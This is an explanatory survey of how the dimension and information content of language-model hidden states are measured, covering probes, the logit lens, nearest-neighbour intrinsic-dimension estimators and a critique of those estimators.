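# Dimension and information content in the intermediate layers of language models

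## What is a hidden state, and how does its dimension differ from its information content?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Most current models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Between layers, each token is represented by a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, called its hidden state. Researchers study hidden states because they often contain information that never appears in the model's written output.

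The width of a hidden state is the number of coordinates in its vector. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on a family of language models, gives widths of 4,096 for the model with 8 billion parameters, 8,192 for the one with 70 billion and 16,384 for the one with 405 billion. These figures don't measure how much information a hidden state contains.

### From a sentence to a prediction

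The unfinished sentence "She poured milk into her" has five tokens if each word is one token. The smallest Llama 3 model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and an embedding matrix, a table with one row of 4,096 numbers for each token. The model looks up the row, or vector, for each of the five tokens. At this stage, the vector for "her" is the same in every text that contains the word.

The vectors then pass through 32 layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes both. The attention block has several heads. At the position of "her", each head computes a weight for every word up to and including "her", and the weights add up to one. The head multiplies each of these words' vectors by a learned matrix and takes the weighted sum of the results.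 Later positions get no weight, so no information flows from "her" back to "milk". The feed-forward block expands the vector at each position to 14,336 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down to 4,096. It works on one position at a time, so information about "milk" can reach the position of "her" only through attention.

Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

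hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel between layers. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum until another layer cancels it, and the stream's dimensions act like memory or bandwidth. They argue that this bandwidth is scarce. A feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, so halfway up a 50-layer model there are 100 neurons per coordinate below and another 100 above, all communicating through the same vector. They also observe that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. Individual coordinates therefore have no privileged meaning,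 which is one reason to distrust their number as a measure of information content.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on the transformer architecture, accepts that the updates are additive but argues that this doesn't make the stream linear in any useful sense, because each added vector depends nonlinearly on the ones before it. If someone alters the hidden state at layer 10, layers 11 to 32 will add different vectors than they otherwise would have, and the resulting change in the final hidden state need not resemble the change at layer 10.

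After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "her" by another table, the unembedding matrix. The result is one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

### One position or a whole layer

At every layer, the example sentence has five hidden states, one per token. Stacked, they form a 5 × 4,096 matrix, which contains 20,480 numbers. Ferrando and colleagues use a small *x* for the vector at one position and a capital *X* for the matrix of all positions. This distinction matters because some results about "the hidden state" hold for the matrix but not for the vector.

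Under causal attention, each position can draw only on itself and the positions before it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that the last position is therefore the only one with access to the entire input, which makes it the natural place to look for anything that depends on the full text. But the vector there need not contain everything the position has access to. If the vector at "her" shows no trace of "milk" at layer 10, the word may still be encoded in the vector at "milk", and an attention head in layer 20 can retrieve it from there.

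In some newer models, "width" could mean either the size of the vector each block processes or the total size of several parallel streams kept between blocks. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has a hidden dimension of 7,168, and each block takes in and outputs vectors of that size. Between blocks, the model keeps four streams for each token, or 28,672 numbers in total. At each step, learned weights blend the four streams into one input, mix the streams with each other, and spread the block's output back across them. *Motif 3* (2026) also describes a model with four streams. Most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to these models, according to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of multi-stream models.

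### Information in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty using probabilities. Suppose that, across many texts, the word after "She poured milk into her" is "tea" half the time, "coffee" a quarter of the time, and "bowl" and "glass" an eighth of the time each.

- Entropy is the average of log₂(1/*p*) over the outcomes, where *p* is each outcome's probability. Here it is 1.75 bits, which is also the average number of yes/no questions that a good guesser needs to find the word.
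- Cross-entropy is the same average for a predictor that may have the probabilities wrong. One that gives each of the four words a quarter scores 2 bits. Language models train by lowering this quantity.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the excess of cross-entropy over entropy, here 0.25 bits. It is not a distance, since in general swapping the two distributions changes the value (in this example it happens not to).
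- Mutual information is the drop in entropy about one thing on learning another. A hint that reveals only whether the word is "tea" leaves 0 bits of uncertainty half the time and 1.5 bits the other half, so 0.75 on average. The hint carries 1.75 − 0.75 = 1 bit about the word.
- The data processing inequality is the theorem that no processing of a signal can increase its mutual information with the thing it is about. If a careless messenger reverses the hint 11% of the time, about half a bit gets through, and nothing that the recipient does to the message alone will bring back the rest.

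The difference between vector and matrix matters for the last of these. A layer computes its whole matrix from the previous layer's matrix and nothing else that varies with the text, so the information the matrix carries about the input cannot increase from layer to layer. The information at a single position can. Among texts whose fifth word is "her", the embedding at that position is always the same vector, so it carries zero bits about the third word. After one round of attention, the vector at that position can carry several bits about it.

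### Why dimension and information come apart

A vector with a million coordinates carries only one bit of information if it is always either all zeros or all ones, with equal probability. Any single coordinate would carry the same information.

The opposite case is a single real number with unlimited precision. *Elegance, Facts, and Scientific Truths* (2024) recounts Émile Borel's observation that the infinite decimals of one real number could in principle contain the answers to all the yes/no questions that any human language can express. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) uses much the same idea to construct a smooth function with one adjustable parameter that can approximate any dataset, including images and sound, as closely as desired. The parameter's digits encode all of the data. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the information an actual hidden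 state can hold is limited by precision as much as by the number of coordinates.

The word "dimension" is ambiguous. Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, when they began recording from many neurons at once, and Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, separate three senses. The ambient dimension is the number of neurons recorded, which corresponds to a hidden state's width. The embedding dimension, called the linear dimension for hidden states, is the number of straight directions that the activity spreads over. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent variables needed to locate a point on the shape that the activity forms. They give the example of a ring, which has an intrinsic dimension of one because a single angle locates any point on it. Its embedding dimension is two if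 the ring is flat and three or more if it is warped. In mice, the activity of cells that track the direction of the head forms a twisted ring of this kind.

None of the three numbers measures how much information a point on the ring carries. If its angle takes 360 equally likely values, the point carries about 8.5 bits to a reader who can tell them all apart but 2 bits to one who can make out only the quadrant, although the ring has the same shape in both cases.

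### Five quantities

The table lists the five quantities that discussions of hidden states tend to run together, with their values for the million-coordinate vector.

| Quantity | What it counts | What one must specify | The two-valued vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | Coordinates | The architecture | 1,000,000 |
| Dimension in use | Directions or independent variables along which hidden states vary | A set of texts and a method of estimation | 1 (linear) |
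| Capacity | Bits that one could write in and read back | Number format and noise | At most 16 million bits, at 16 bits per coordinate |
| Information content | Bits carried about some quantity | The quantity and a distribution of texts | 1 bit about which value occurred |
| Usable information | Bits that a limited reader can extract | All of that, and the reader | 1 bit for a linear classifier |

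The number of bits in a hidden state is undefined until we specify what the information is about and which collection of texts we are considering. If every text in the collection opens with the same word, the hidden states at the first position are all identical and carry no information about which text is which, however wide the model is. The same vectors become informative once the collection includes texts that open with other words.

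Usable information needs a fuller definition, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply. Their motivating case is an intercepted message in cipher. By Shannon's measure the message carries as much about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, since unlimited computation would decrypt it. To anyone with ordinary means it carries next to nothing. They therefore fix a family *V* of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers, and define

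Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

where Hᵥ(Y | X) is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in the family can reach on Y when it sees X, and Hᵥ(Y) is the lowest it can reach without seeing X. If the family contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family it is usually less, and it cannot be more so long as the family can at least match the overall frequencies of Y.

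A hidden state can contain information that a linear classifier cannot extract. Suppose a state has two coordinates, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier must predict whether they have the same sign. The coordinates determine the answer, so the state contains one bit of information about it. But a linear classifier can only weight the coordinates and add them, and no choice of weights improves on assigning each answer a probability of 50%, so it extracts zero bits. If the next layer multiplies the coordinates and stores the product, a linear classifier can extract the full bit, even though the multiplication added no information.

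Xu and colleagues present this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies their measure to testing datasets, instead describes processing as making existing information easier to use without creating any, so the inequality stands. The second description is safer because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and doesn't apply to usable information, which is a different quantity. More recently, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computation can learn from a dataset, excluding whatever that observer can't predict, such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator.

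### Probes and the logit lens

A probe is a small classifier or regressor, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property from hidden states. They take its accuracy as a sign of how accessible the property is. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) used probes on three models that accept images as well as text. They showed each model a picture and asked for a one-word answer to whether it contained, say, a blue sphere. A yes or no can convey at most one bit. Yet from the hidden states behind that answer, linear probes recovered the object's material and size, the colors of other objects and the amount of noise in the image, nearly all with close to perfect accuracy, though the object's position was harder to recover. So the hidden states held a good deal of information that nobody had asked about. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that a probe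 measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it.

The logit lens, which needs no training, takes a hidden state from an intermediate layer and puts it through the model's own output layer, skipping the remaining layers, to get a provisional next-token prediction. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in the post *interpreting GPT*, using a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Early layers often gave nonsense, while middle layers tended to give a decent guess that later layers refined. After "model with 175", for instance, the lens showed "million" partway through the layers, but the model's final prediction was a comma. In another test, the text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma". The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top prediction only in the very last layers.

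The information may have been in the hidden state before the logit lens could show it. nostalgebraist warned that hidden states probably contain other information that the lens cannot show, and noted that a model could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer, which would preserve all the information but make the lens's output gibberish. The lens does fail on some real models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that, on GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. The tuned lens, which first applies a learned linear correction and offset for each layer, got sensible predictions from the same hidden states.

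## How many dimensions do hidden states occupy at each layer?

At any layer, the hidden states of the smallest Llama 3 model are points in a 4,096-dimensional space. To estimate how much of that space they occupy, researchers run the model on thousands of texts and analyze the hidden states from one layer. Methods that count the straight directions along which the points vary can give hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while methods that compare the distances between neighboring points mostly give between 5 and 40.

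### Counting straight directions

Principal component analysis finds the straight direction along which the cloud varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on. One measure of linear dimension is the number of these directions, or components, that it takes to cover some share of the variance, often 90%. The choice of 90% is arbitrary. The participation ratio does without a threshold. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the components, then

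participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

When ten components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. With variances of 8, 1 and 1 it is 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variance lies along one direction. A cruder relative, the stable rank, divides the total variance by the largest single one, which gives 1.25 here. (Matrix-based entropy applies an entropy formula to much the same numbers.)

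Measures of linear dimension can differ widely on the same set of hidden states. Suppose one component holds half the variance and 100 others share the other half equally. Covering 90% of the variance takes 81 components, but the participation ratio is about 4 and the stable rank is 2. A figure for linear dimension is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

Wang (2026), in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, measures the dimension of the hidden state in a small model with 130 million parameters. The model updates one state vector of 2,496 numbers at every token and can consult a separate memory, whereas a transformer has a stack of layers. Across more than 16,000 of these vectors, 1,131 components account for 90% of the variance and 2,099 account for 99%. The participation ratio is 398. The stable rank is 40, which means the largest component holds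 only about 2.5% of the variance, and the rest is spread over most of the other dimensions. Wang trained one copy of the model and took no matching measurements on a transformer. Results for a transformer might well differ, because this model has to carry its recent context in one vector, while a transformer can retrieve context from earlier positions through attention.

### Counting dimensions from neighbors

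A curved cloud of points spans more linear dimensions than it has independent coordinates, as the ring did. Nearest-neighbor estimators avoid this problem by using only small neighborhoods, where a smooth curved surface is almost flat.

The simplest is TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017. It uses two distances for each point: r₁ to the nearest neighbor and r₂ to the second nearest. Assume that the points lie evenly scattered, at least locally, on a surface of dimension *d*. Now draw a ball around one point that reaches exactly as far as its second neighbor. The first neighbor is somewhere inside, and because the scatter is even, it is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The volume of a ball of radius *r* grows as *r* to the power *d*. The chance that the first neighbor lies within a distance r₂/*x* is therefore (1/*x*) to the power *d*. Writing μ for the ratio r₂/r₁,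 this means that

P(μ > *x*) = *x*^(−*d*), for *x* of 1 or more

This is a power law whose exponent is the dimension. Taking natural logarithms turns it into P(ln μ > *t*) = e^(−*dt*), an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/*d*. So the estimate is

*d* = 1 / (mean of ln μ over all points)

If the mean log ratio is 0.05, the estimated dimension is 20, and the second neighbor is typically only about 5% farther away than the first. On a flat sheet, where *d* is 2, the mean log ratio would be 0.5 and the second neighbor would typically be 65% farther away. The gap shrinks in higher dimensions because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so both neighbors tend to be about equally far away. This also makes high estimates sensitive to small changes in the mean log ratio. A drop from 0.05 to 0.04 raises the estimate from 20 to 25.

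The maximum likelihood estimator, which Levina and Bickel proposed in 2004, uses *k* neighbors of each point instead of two:

*d*(point) = 1 / (mean of ln(r*ₖ*/r*ⱼ*) over *j* = 1, …, *k* − 1)

It then averages over the points. With *k* = 2, it is the same as TwoNN if it averages the logarithms before the final inversion.

GRIDE, which Denti and colleagues published in 2022, compares more distant neighbors: the 2*k*-th with the *k*-th. Under the same assumption of even scatter, the ratio μ of their distances has the density

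*f*(μ) = *d* (μ^*d* − 1)^(*k*−1) / (B(*k*,*k*) μ^(*d*(2*k*−1)+1))

where B is the beta function, a normalizing constant. The estimate is the *d* that makes the observed ratios most probable. Setting *k* = 1 gives back TwoNN's power law. Larger values of *k* measure the cloud at a coarser scale, and scale matters. A woolen thread is three-dimensional to someone who can see its fibers, one-dimensional from a little farther off, and three-dimensional again if it is wound into a ball. For hidden states, noise tends to inflate estimates at the finest scales and curvature distorts them at the coarsest, so users of GRIDE try a series of values of *k* and look for a range where the answer holds steady.

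### The hump in the middle layers

Ansuini and colleagues (2019) found that intrinsic dimension rises and then falls across the layers of image-classifying networks. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani et al., 2023) looked for the same pattern in transformers trained on protein sequences and images. It found an early peak, then a valley, and less consistent signs of a second peak. Its work on language was preliminary, covering one model and one dataset.

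Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied five language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They drew 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three text collections and kept only the hidden state at the last token of each passage. They then estimated the dimension at each layer with GRIDE, usually with *k* around 32. The estimates were on the order of 10, hundreds of times smaller than the width. In four of the models, the dimension began to rise at about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In the fifth, Meta's OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. In all five, the dimension rose again near the last layer, usually by a smaller amount.

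The hump depends on a trained model processing real text. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, the dimension stayed low at every layer. They also measured copies of one model, Pythia, saved at different stages of training, and the hump was larger in later copies.

Probes trained on early layers can identify a passage's length and which words it contains, but this ability declines as the dimension rises toward its peak. Probes for grammar and meaning improve over the same layers. Their accuracy at detecting two swapped neighboring words, two clauses in the wrong order, or a randomly replaced noun or verb came close to its best within the peak. The accuracy of linear classifiers for film review sentiment and comment toxicity also leveled off there. Accuracy on most of these tasks stayed high through the later layers, after the dimension had fallen, so a high dimension is not necessary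 to keep this information accessible, though it may be involved in computing it in the first place.

The peak layers of different models also resemble each other. To measure this, Cheng and colleagues took each passage's nearest neighbor in one model and found where it ranked by distance from the same passage in another model. The information imbalance is the average of these ranks, scaled so that 0 means perfect prediction and about 1 means none. It was low between the peak layers of two models, so passages close together in one tended to be close together in the other. Pythia and OPT, which had the highest dimensions, predicted neighbors in the other models better than the reverse. But some pairs of layers outside the peaks matched just as well.

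Models whose peak began earlier tended to predict the next token better. The rank correlation between the layer where the peak began and the model's average surprisal (its cross-entropy on the text) was 0.65. Surprisal correlated more weakly with the height of the peak, at −0.46, and that correlation was not statistically significant. Both correlations use 15 points, one for each of five models on each text collection. With so few models, one of which peaks some ten layers later than the others, I would not rely much on either correlation.

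Cheng and colleagues found that information about meaning was concentrated at the peak, whereas the earlier study by Valeriani and colleagues found it in the valley after the peak. The two studies used different methods. The earlier one averaged the hidden states of all tokens in a sequence, and it tested for meaning by checking whether nearest neighbors belonged to the same class.

### Estimates from more models

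*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025), the largest survey so far, covers 28 open models. It measures the dimension of the vectors at the last token of multiple-choice prompts, where the model has to produce the letter of its answer. Estimates from TwoNN, maximum likelihood and GRIDE ranged from about 5 to 37, against widths of 768 to 4,096. The hump was clearest in what the feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream, while the dimension of the hidden states themselves changed more smoothly. The hump was also sharper on a test of cause and effect than on science questions that mostly require recalling facts.

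Joshi and colleagues also applied the logit lens to each layer and found that accuracy often jumped at or just after the peak in dimension. They treat this as only a correlation. The dimension at the last layer was a poor predictor of a model's performance. Its weak correlation with accuracy disappeared when they excluded models that did no better than the baseline.

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, estimated the dimension of hidden states in six smaller models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The cloud at each layer contained about 1,800 hidden states, one for every token position in a set of Wikipedia passages. The TwoNN estimates peaked at 19.2 to 22.1, and the maximum likelihood estimates at 23.1 to 29.8. By the last layer, the maximum likelihood estimates had fallen to between 11 and 17.

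Width had surprisingly little effect on the peak dimension estimate. The larger OPT model has a width of 2,048, compared with 768 for the smaller one, but its TwoNN peak is only 20.9, compared with 19.5. Switching estimators on the larger model makes a bigger difference, raising the peak from 20.9 to 29.1. The TwoNN peaks could be similar because of something about language, or because high dimensions are hard to tell apart with so few points. That difficulty is part of a wider theoretical case against these estimates.

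The texts matter as well. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena*, compared sets of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, using TwoNN on the last token in six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The dimension largely followed the length of the input. It was highest for 100-word passages, lower for 18-word sentences and lowest for sentences of about 8 to 13 words. Comparisons are therefore safest between sentences of matched length:

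- **Nested clauses.** One set chained clauses with "and" ("The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting"), and the other replaced "and" with "that", so that each clause sits inside the one before. The two curves ran together through the early layers. Around the usual peak they separated, and the nested sentences kept the higher dimension from there on.
- **Interrupted clauses.** "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" is harder for people to process than "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting". It had the higher dimension only up to about the peak. After that the curves merged, and in four of the six models they crossed. The second sentence ends inside a nested clause and the first does not, which may explain the crossing, since the measurement uses the last token.
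- **Ambiguity.** In "The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold", either woman could have given birth. Such sentences had a slightly higher dimension than unambiguous ones at most layers, with no clear link to the peak.

Baroni and colleagues then removed one layer at a time and checked whether the model still predicted the same next token. For the nested sentences, removing a layer within the peak markedly reduced agreement in four of the six models. This result goes beyond correlation by showing that those layers matter for nested sentences, but it does not show that they matter because of their high dimension.

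### How 20 and 1,131 can both be right

Intrinsic dimension and linear measures of dimension can differ greatly, even for a single curve. Let *t* vary uniformly from 0 to 2π, and place a point at the coordinates cos *t*, sin *t*, cos 2*t*, sin 2*t*, and so on up to cos 500*t*, sin 500*t*. The intrinsic dimension is 1, because *t* alone locates any point. But all 1,000 coordinates have the same variance and are uncorrelated, so it takes 900 principal components to cover 90% of the variance, and the participation ratio is 1,000.

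A cloud made of separate patches has the same effect without any curvature. Suppose texts about cooking vary along 20 directions, texts about law along 20 others, and so on for 100 topics, each in its own part of the space. A point's nearest neighbors would nearly all share its topic, so TwoNN would estimate about 20 dimensions. Principal component analysis, which analyzes the whole cloud, would find around 2,000.

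Either kind of structure, or both, could account for the gap in real models. But the figures of 20 and 1,131 come from different models, and Wang made no nearest-neighbor estimate for the single-layer model, so the size of the gap there is unknown.

The linear dimension, not the intrinsic one, determines how far the vectors can be shortened by projecting them onto fewer directions. So although Mabrok describes a peak intrinsic dimension of about 20 as using 1 to 3% of the available dimensions, the rest of the vector isn't necessarily spare. Projecting the curve above onto 20 directions would discard 98% of its variance, even though its intrinsic dimension is 1. Recovering the one number that locates a point would take a nonlinear method. Neighbor methods can also overestimate the curve's dimension. With only a few hundred points along it, a point's nearest neighbors would mostly lie on unrelated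 stretches, and TwoNN would return a number far above 1.

### Many prompts or one

Most of the studies above take one hidden state from each of thousands of texts, so the dimension they measure describes how texts differ from one another. The dimension of the hidden states of all the tokens in a single text describes how positions within that text differ, and it can behave in the opposite way.

Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, measured this second kind of cloud. They took 2,244 prompts, cut each to 1,024 tokens, and estimated a separate dimension for every prompt at every layer of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. The dimension again peaked in the early to middle layers. Shuffling the tokens raised this peak, whereas shuffling lowers the peak when the cloud is made of the last tokens of many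 prompts. They suggest that the last-token peak falls because the last tokens of shuffled passages are less likely to share meaning with one another. They link the higher peak within a prompt to the difficulty of predicting scrambled text.

That explanation draws on their main result, that prompts with a higher average next-token loss have a higher dimension. In all three models the correlation was strongest around the peak. For OPT-6.7B the rank correlation was 0.69 using TwoNN, and 0.73 when comparing the eighth neighbor with the fourth. Earlier work on last tokens, using TwoNN and the same model, found only 0.13. The comparison is a little unfair because the earlier figure used one point per text collection, while the new ones use one per prompt, which gives far more data.

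Viswanathan and colleagues use a simplified case to suggest why dimension might follow loss at the last layer. Suppose only *D* tokens are possible, and their logits vary independently between 0 and 1. The logits then occupy *D* dimensions, and the entropy of the prediction is close to log *D*, so doubling the number of candidates adds about one bit. In Llama, the dimension of the last hidden states tracks that of the logits almost perfectly (their logarithms have a correlation of 0.96), but the dimension of the logits is much more weakly correlated with the average entropy (0.43). The argument also covers only the last layer, so it doesn't explain why the correlation between dimension and loss is strongest in the middle layers.

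Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, studied a third kind of cloud. They had models write out solutions to school math problems and collected the newest hidden state at every step. The dimension, measured with the maximum likelihood estimator, fell in the middle layers instead of forming a hump. In those layers, a probe trained to recognize patterns such as ABBA in one set of words ("cat dog dog cat") transferred best to a different set ("oil pig pig oil"), and the individual words became harder to recover.

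Zhang and colleagues also conclude that middle layers turn words into something more abstract, but they associate the change with a low dimension, whereas Cheng and colleagues associate it with a high one. Both measurements can be sound because the clouds of points differ enough. Successive steps of one solution share nearly all their text, so a point's closest neighbors may well be other steps of the same solution. However, the conflict undermines any general rule that a high or low dimension indicates abstraction.

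### Examples in the prompt and fine-tuning

*A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (Janapati and Ji, 2025) compares two common ways to adapt a model to a task. In-context learning puts worked examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged, while fine-tuning adjusts them. The study applies TwoNN to the last token of each prompt, across four models and eight datasets. For fine-tuning it uses LoRA, which trains small matrices that are added to the existing weights.

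Prompts with five or more examples produced a higher dimension than fine-tuning on 1,000 examples did, by 12 or 13 on average across the layers. Fine-tuned models stayed close in dimension to the original model with no examples in its prompt, but they were more accurate on average than prompted models on every dataset. They scored 94% at judging whether film reviews were positive, against 83% for prompts with ten examples. Adding more than about five to ten examples to a prompt didn't raise the dimension further, and sometimes lowered it. The hump appeared consistently on news articles but not on a task of spotting duplicate questions.

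Other results suggest the opposite. According to Janapati and Ji, *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) found that fine-tuning generally gave a higher dimension than few-shot learning. That study used GRIDE on six Llama and Mistral models. The number of examples made little difference to the dimension in the early layers but affected it from the middle of the network onward. In the last layers, the dimension was lowest in the setups where hidden states clustered most closely by the letter of the answer. Joshi and colleagues likewise found that more examples lowered the dimension at the last layer. The choice of layers may partly explain the conflict, since Janapati and Ji averaged over the whole network, and a drop in the last few layers would barely change that average.

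## Do the dimension estimates measure a real property of the model?

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that nearest-neighbor estimates do not track the intrinsic dimension of hidden states, even in relative terms. If they are right, the hump in the estimates at the middle layers does not reflect a rise and fall in intrinsic dimension. Their argument from the smoothness of layers has a gap when applied to language models, but their points about discrete inputs and small samples hold.

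### Why smooth layers cannot add dimensions

TwoNN, maximum likelihood and GRIDE all aim at the pointwise dimension. Draw a ball of radius *r* around a hidden state *x*, and let *m*(*r*) be the probability that a randomly chosen hidden state falls inside it. If the states lie along a line, halving the radius halves *m*(*r*). If they lie on a sheet, it quarters it. The pointwise dimension is the exponent in this relationship as the ball shrinks to nothing:

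*d*(*x*) = limit of log *m*(*r*) / log *r* as *r* → 0

A function is Lipschitz if, for some constant *L*, two outputs are never more than *L* times as far apart as their inputs. Such a function can lower the pointwise dimension, for example by flattening a sheet into a line, but it cannot raise it. Everything in a ball of radius *r* around an input lands in a ball of radius *Lr* around the output, so the output ball holds at least as much probability. Multiplying the radius by a constant doesn't change the exponent.

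A Lipschitz map cannot raise the dimension of its input. Linear maps, common activation functions, softmax and normalization are all Lipschitz. Standard attention is Lipschitz only if its inputs are bounded, and Schulte and Rügamer limit their claim accordingly in an appendix. A stack of such layers can therefore only preserve or lower the dimension. But when they ran GRIDE on the last tokens of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts, the estimates rose in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. They conclude that such estimates are "not at all indicative" of the true dimension.

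### The theorem covers whole layers, not last tokens

The theorem assumes that each layer's state depends only on the corresponding state one layer down. This is true of the convolutional image networks tested, where the measurements covered entire layers. TwoNN still rose in those networks, even within a single category of images. In a transformer, the assumption holds for the matrix of all positions but not for the vector at the last position, because attention computes that vector from every position in the layer below.

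Suppose every prompt ends in "her" and the vector at an earlier position varies along a line. In the embedding layer, the vectors at "her" are all the same point, so their dimension is 0. If an attention head then copies the earlier vector into the last position, the vectors at "her" form a line, with dimension 1, and this doesn't violate the Lipschitz condition.

Schulte and Rügamer note that the last hidden state draws on all earlier positions, but they don't consider what this means for the theorem. Their appendix on attention addresses only whether attention is Lipschitz. For last tokens, the theorem implies that the dimension at one position can't exceed the dimension of the whole input. The dimension can still rise within that limit, as one would expect while attention brings in context. So the rise in last-token estimates doesn't contradict the theorem.

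### Discrete inputs have dimension zero

A second argument avoids this problem. The vocabulary and every prompt are finite, so the possible prompts can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each layer can produce only a countable set of vectors. If one of these vectors occurs with probability *c* > 0, a ball of any radius *r* around it has probability *m*(*r*) of at least *c*, so log *m*(*r*) / log *r* goes to zero as *r* shrinks. The true dimension is therefore zero at every layer, for both last tokens and whole matrices, whatever the layers compute. Schulte and Rügamer do not extend this argument to images because they regard pixel values as a rounded record of continuous light, whereas there is nothing halfway between two tokens.

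The proof is correct, but it concerns distances far smaller than any experiment can reach. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² sequences of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones vastly outnumber the 50,000 passages in a typical study, and an estimator can use only the distances between those passages. Since the true dimension is 0, an estimate of 20 can't be treated as an approximation to it, but 20 may still be a good description of the cloud at the spacing of the sample. Dimension can also be useful for discrete data. *Intrinsic dimension estimation for discrete metrics* (2022) defines it as the dimension of the cubic lattice onto which the data can be projected locally without losing much information.

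### High dimensions need too many points

Schulte and Rügamer also tested the estimators on sets of 5,000 points spread evenly through balls of known dimension. TwoNN and maximum likelihood both underestimated the dimension, and the shortfall grew sharply as the true dimension increased.

This may be because the estimators assume that neighbors are close enough for the cloud to look flat and even between them, and in high dimensions even the nearest points are far apart. If points are spread evenly through a 50-dimensional ball of radius 1, the chance that a given point lies within a distance *r* of the center is *r*⁵⁰. With 5,000 points, the one nearest the center is typically about 0.84 away, which is most of the way to the edge. Bringing the nearest point to within 0.1 would take about 10⁵⁰ points.

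Researchers usually call their estimates lower bounds, but that doesn't justify comparing layers, because the estimates may be too low by different amounts in different layers. Noise can instead make estimates too high. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025), TwoNN greatly overestimated the dimension of a synthetic dataset with added noise.

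### What makes the estimates rise

Because the profiles look so alike across models, Schulte and Rügamer looked for another possible cause. They found that hidden states from different prompts move apart as they pass through the layers. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbors grow by similar amounts, which pushes their ratio toward 1 and raises the estimate. If the two nearest neighbors are at distances 10 and 11, for example, the TwoNN formula gives a dimension of about 10.5. Adding 10 to both raises it to about 20.5. In later layers, the farther distances grow slightly faster, and the estimates fall.

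The estimate changes because the distances grow by similar amounts, not by similar factors. Doubling both distances, to 20 and 22, would leave it unchanged. They also found that the vectors get longer through the layers, in a pattern that closely follows the neighbor distances. This explains less than it seems to, because doubling the length of every vector would not change any estimate. In the convolutional image networks, the vectors mostly get shorter, but the estimates still rise.

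They ruled out two other explanations: width and the average cosine similarity between hidden states, which measures how closely the states point in the same direction. Width is 4,096 at every layer of all three language models. The average cosine similarity barely changes across the layers, staying around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia.

The best match was the entropy of the variance across linear directions, which is high when many directions share the variance. It rises and falls at nearly the same points as the GRIDE estimates, and the two curves also resemble each other in image models. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates reflect this linear spread rather than the dimension of a curved surface. Similar curves can't show that the two measures are interchangeable, however, and other work has found differences between intrinsic and linear dimension. Karasan (2026)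 reports in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* that a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension followed how models combine words into meanings, while linear dimension followed more superficial properties of the text.

### Dimension at a chosen scale

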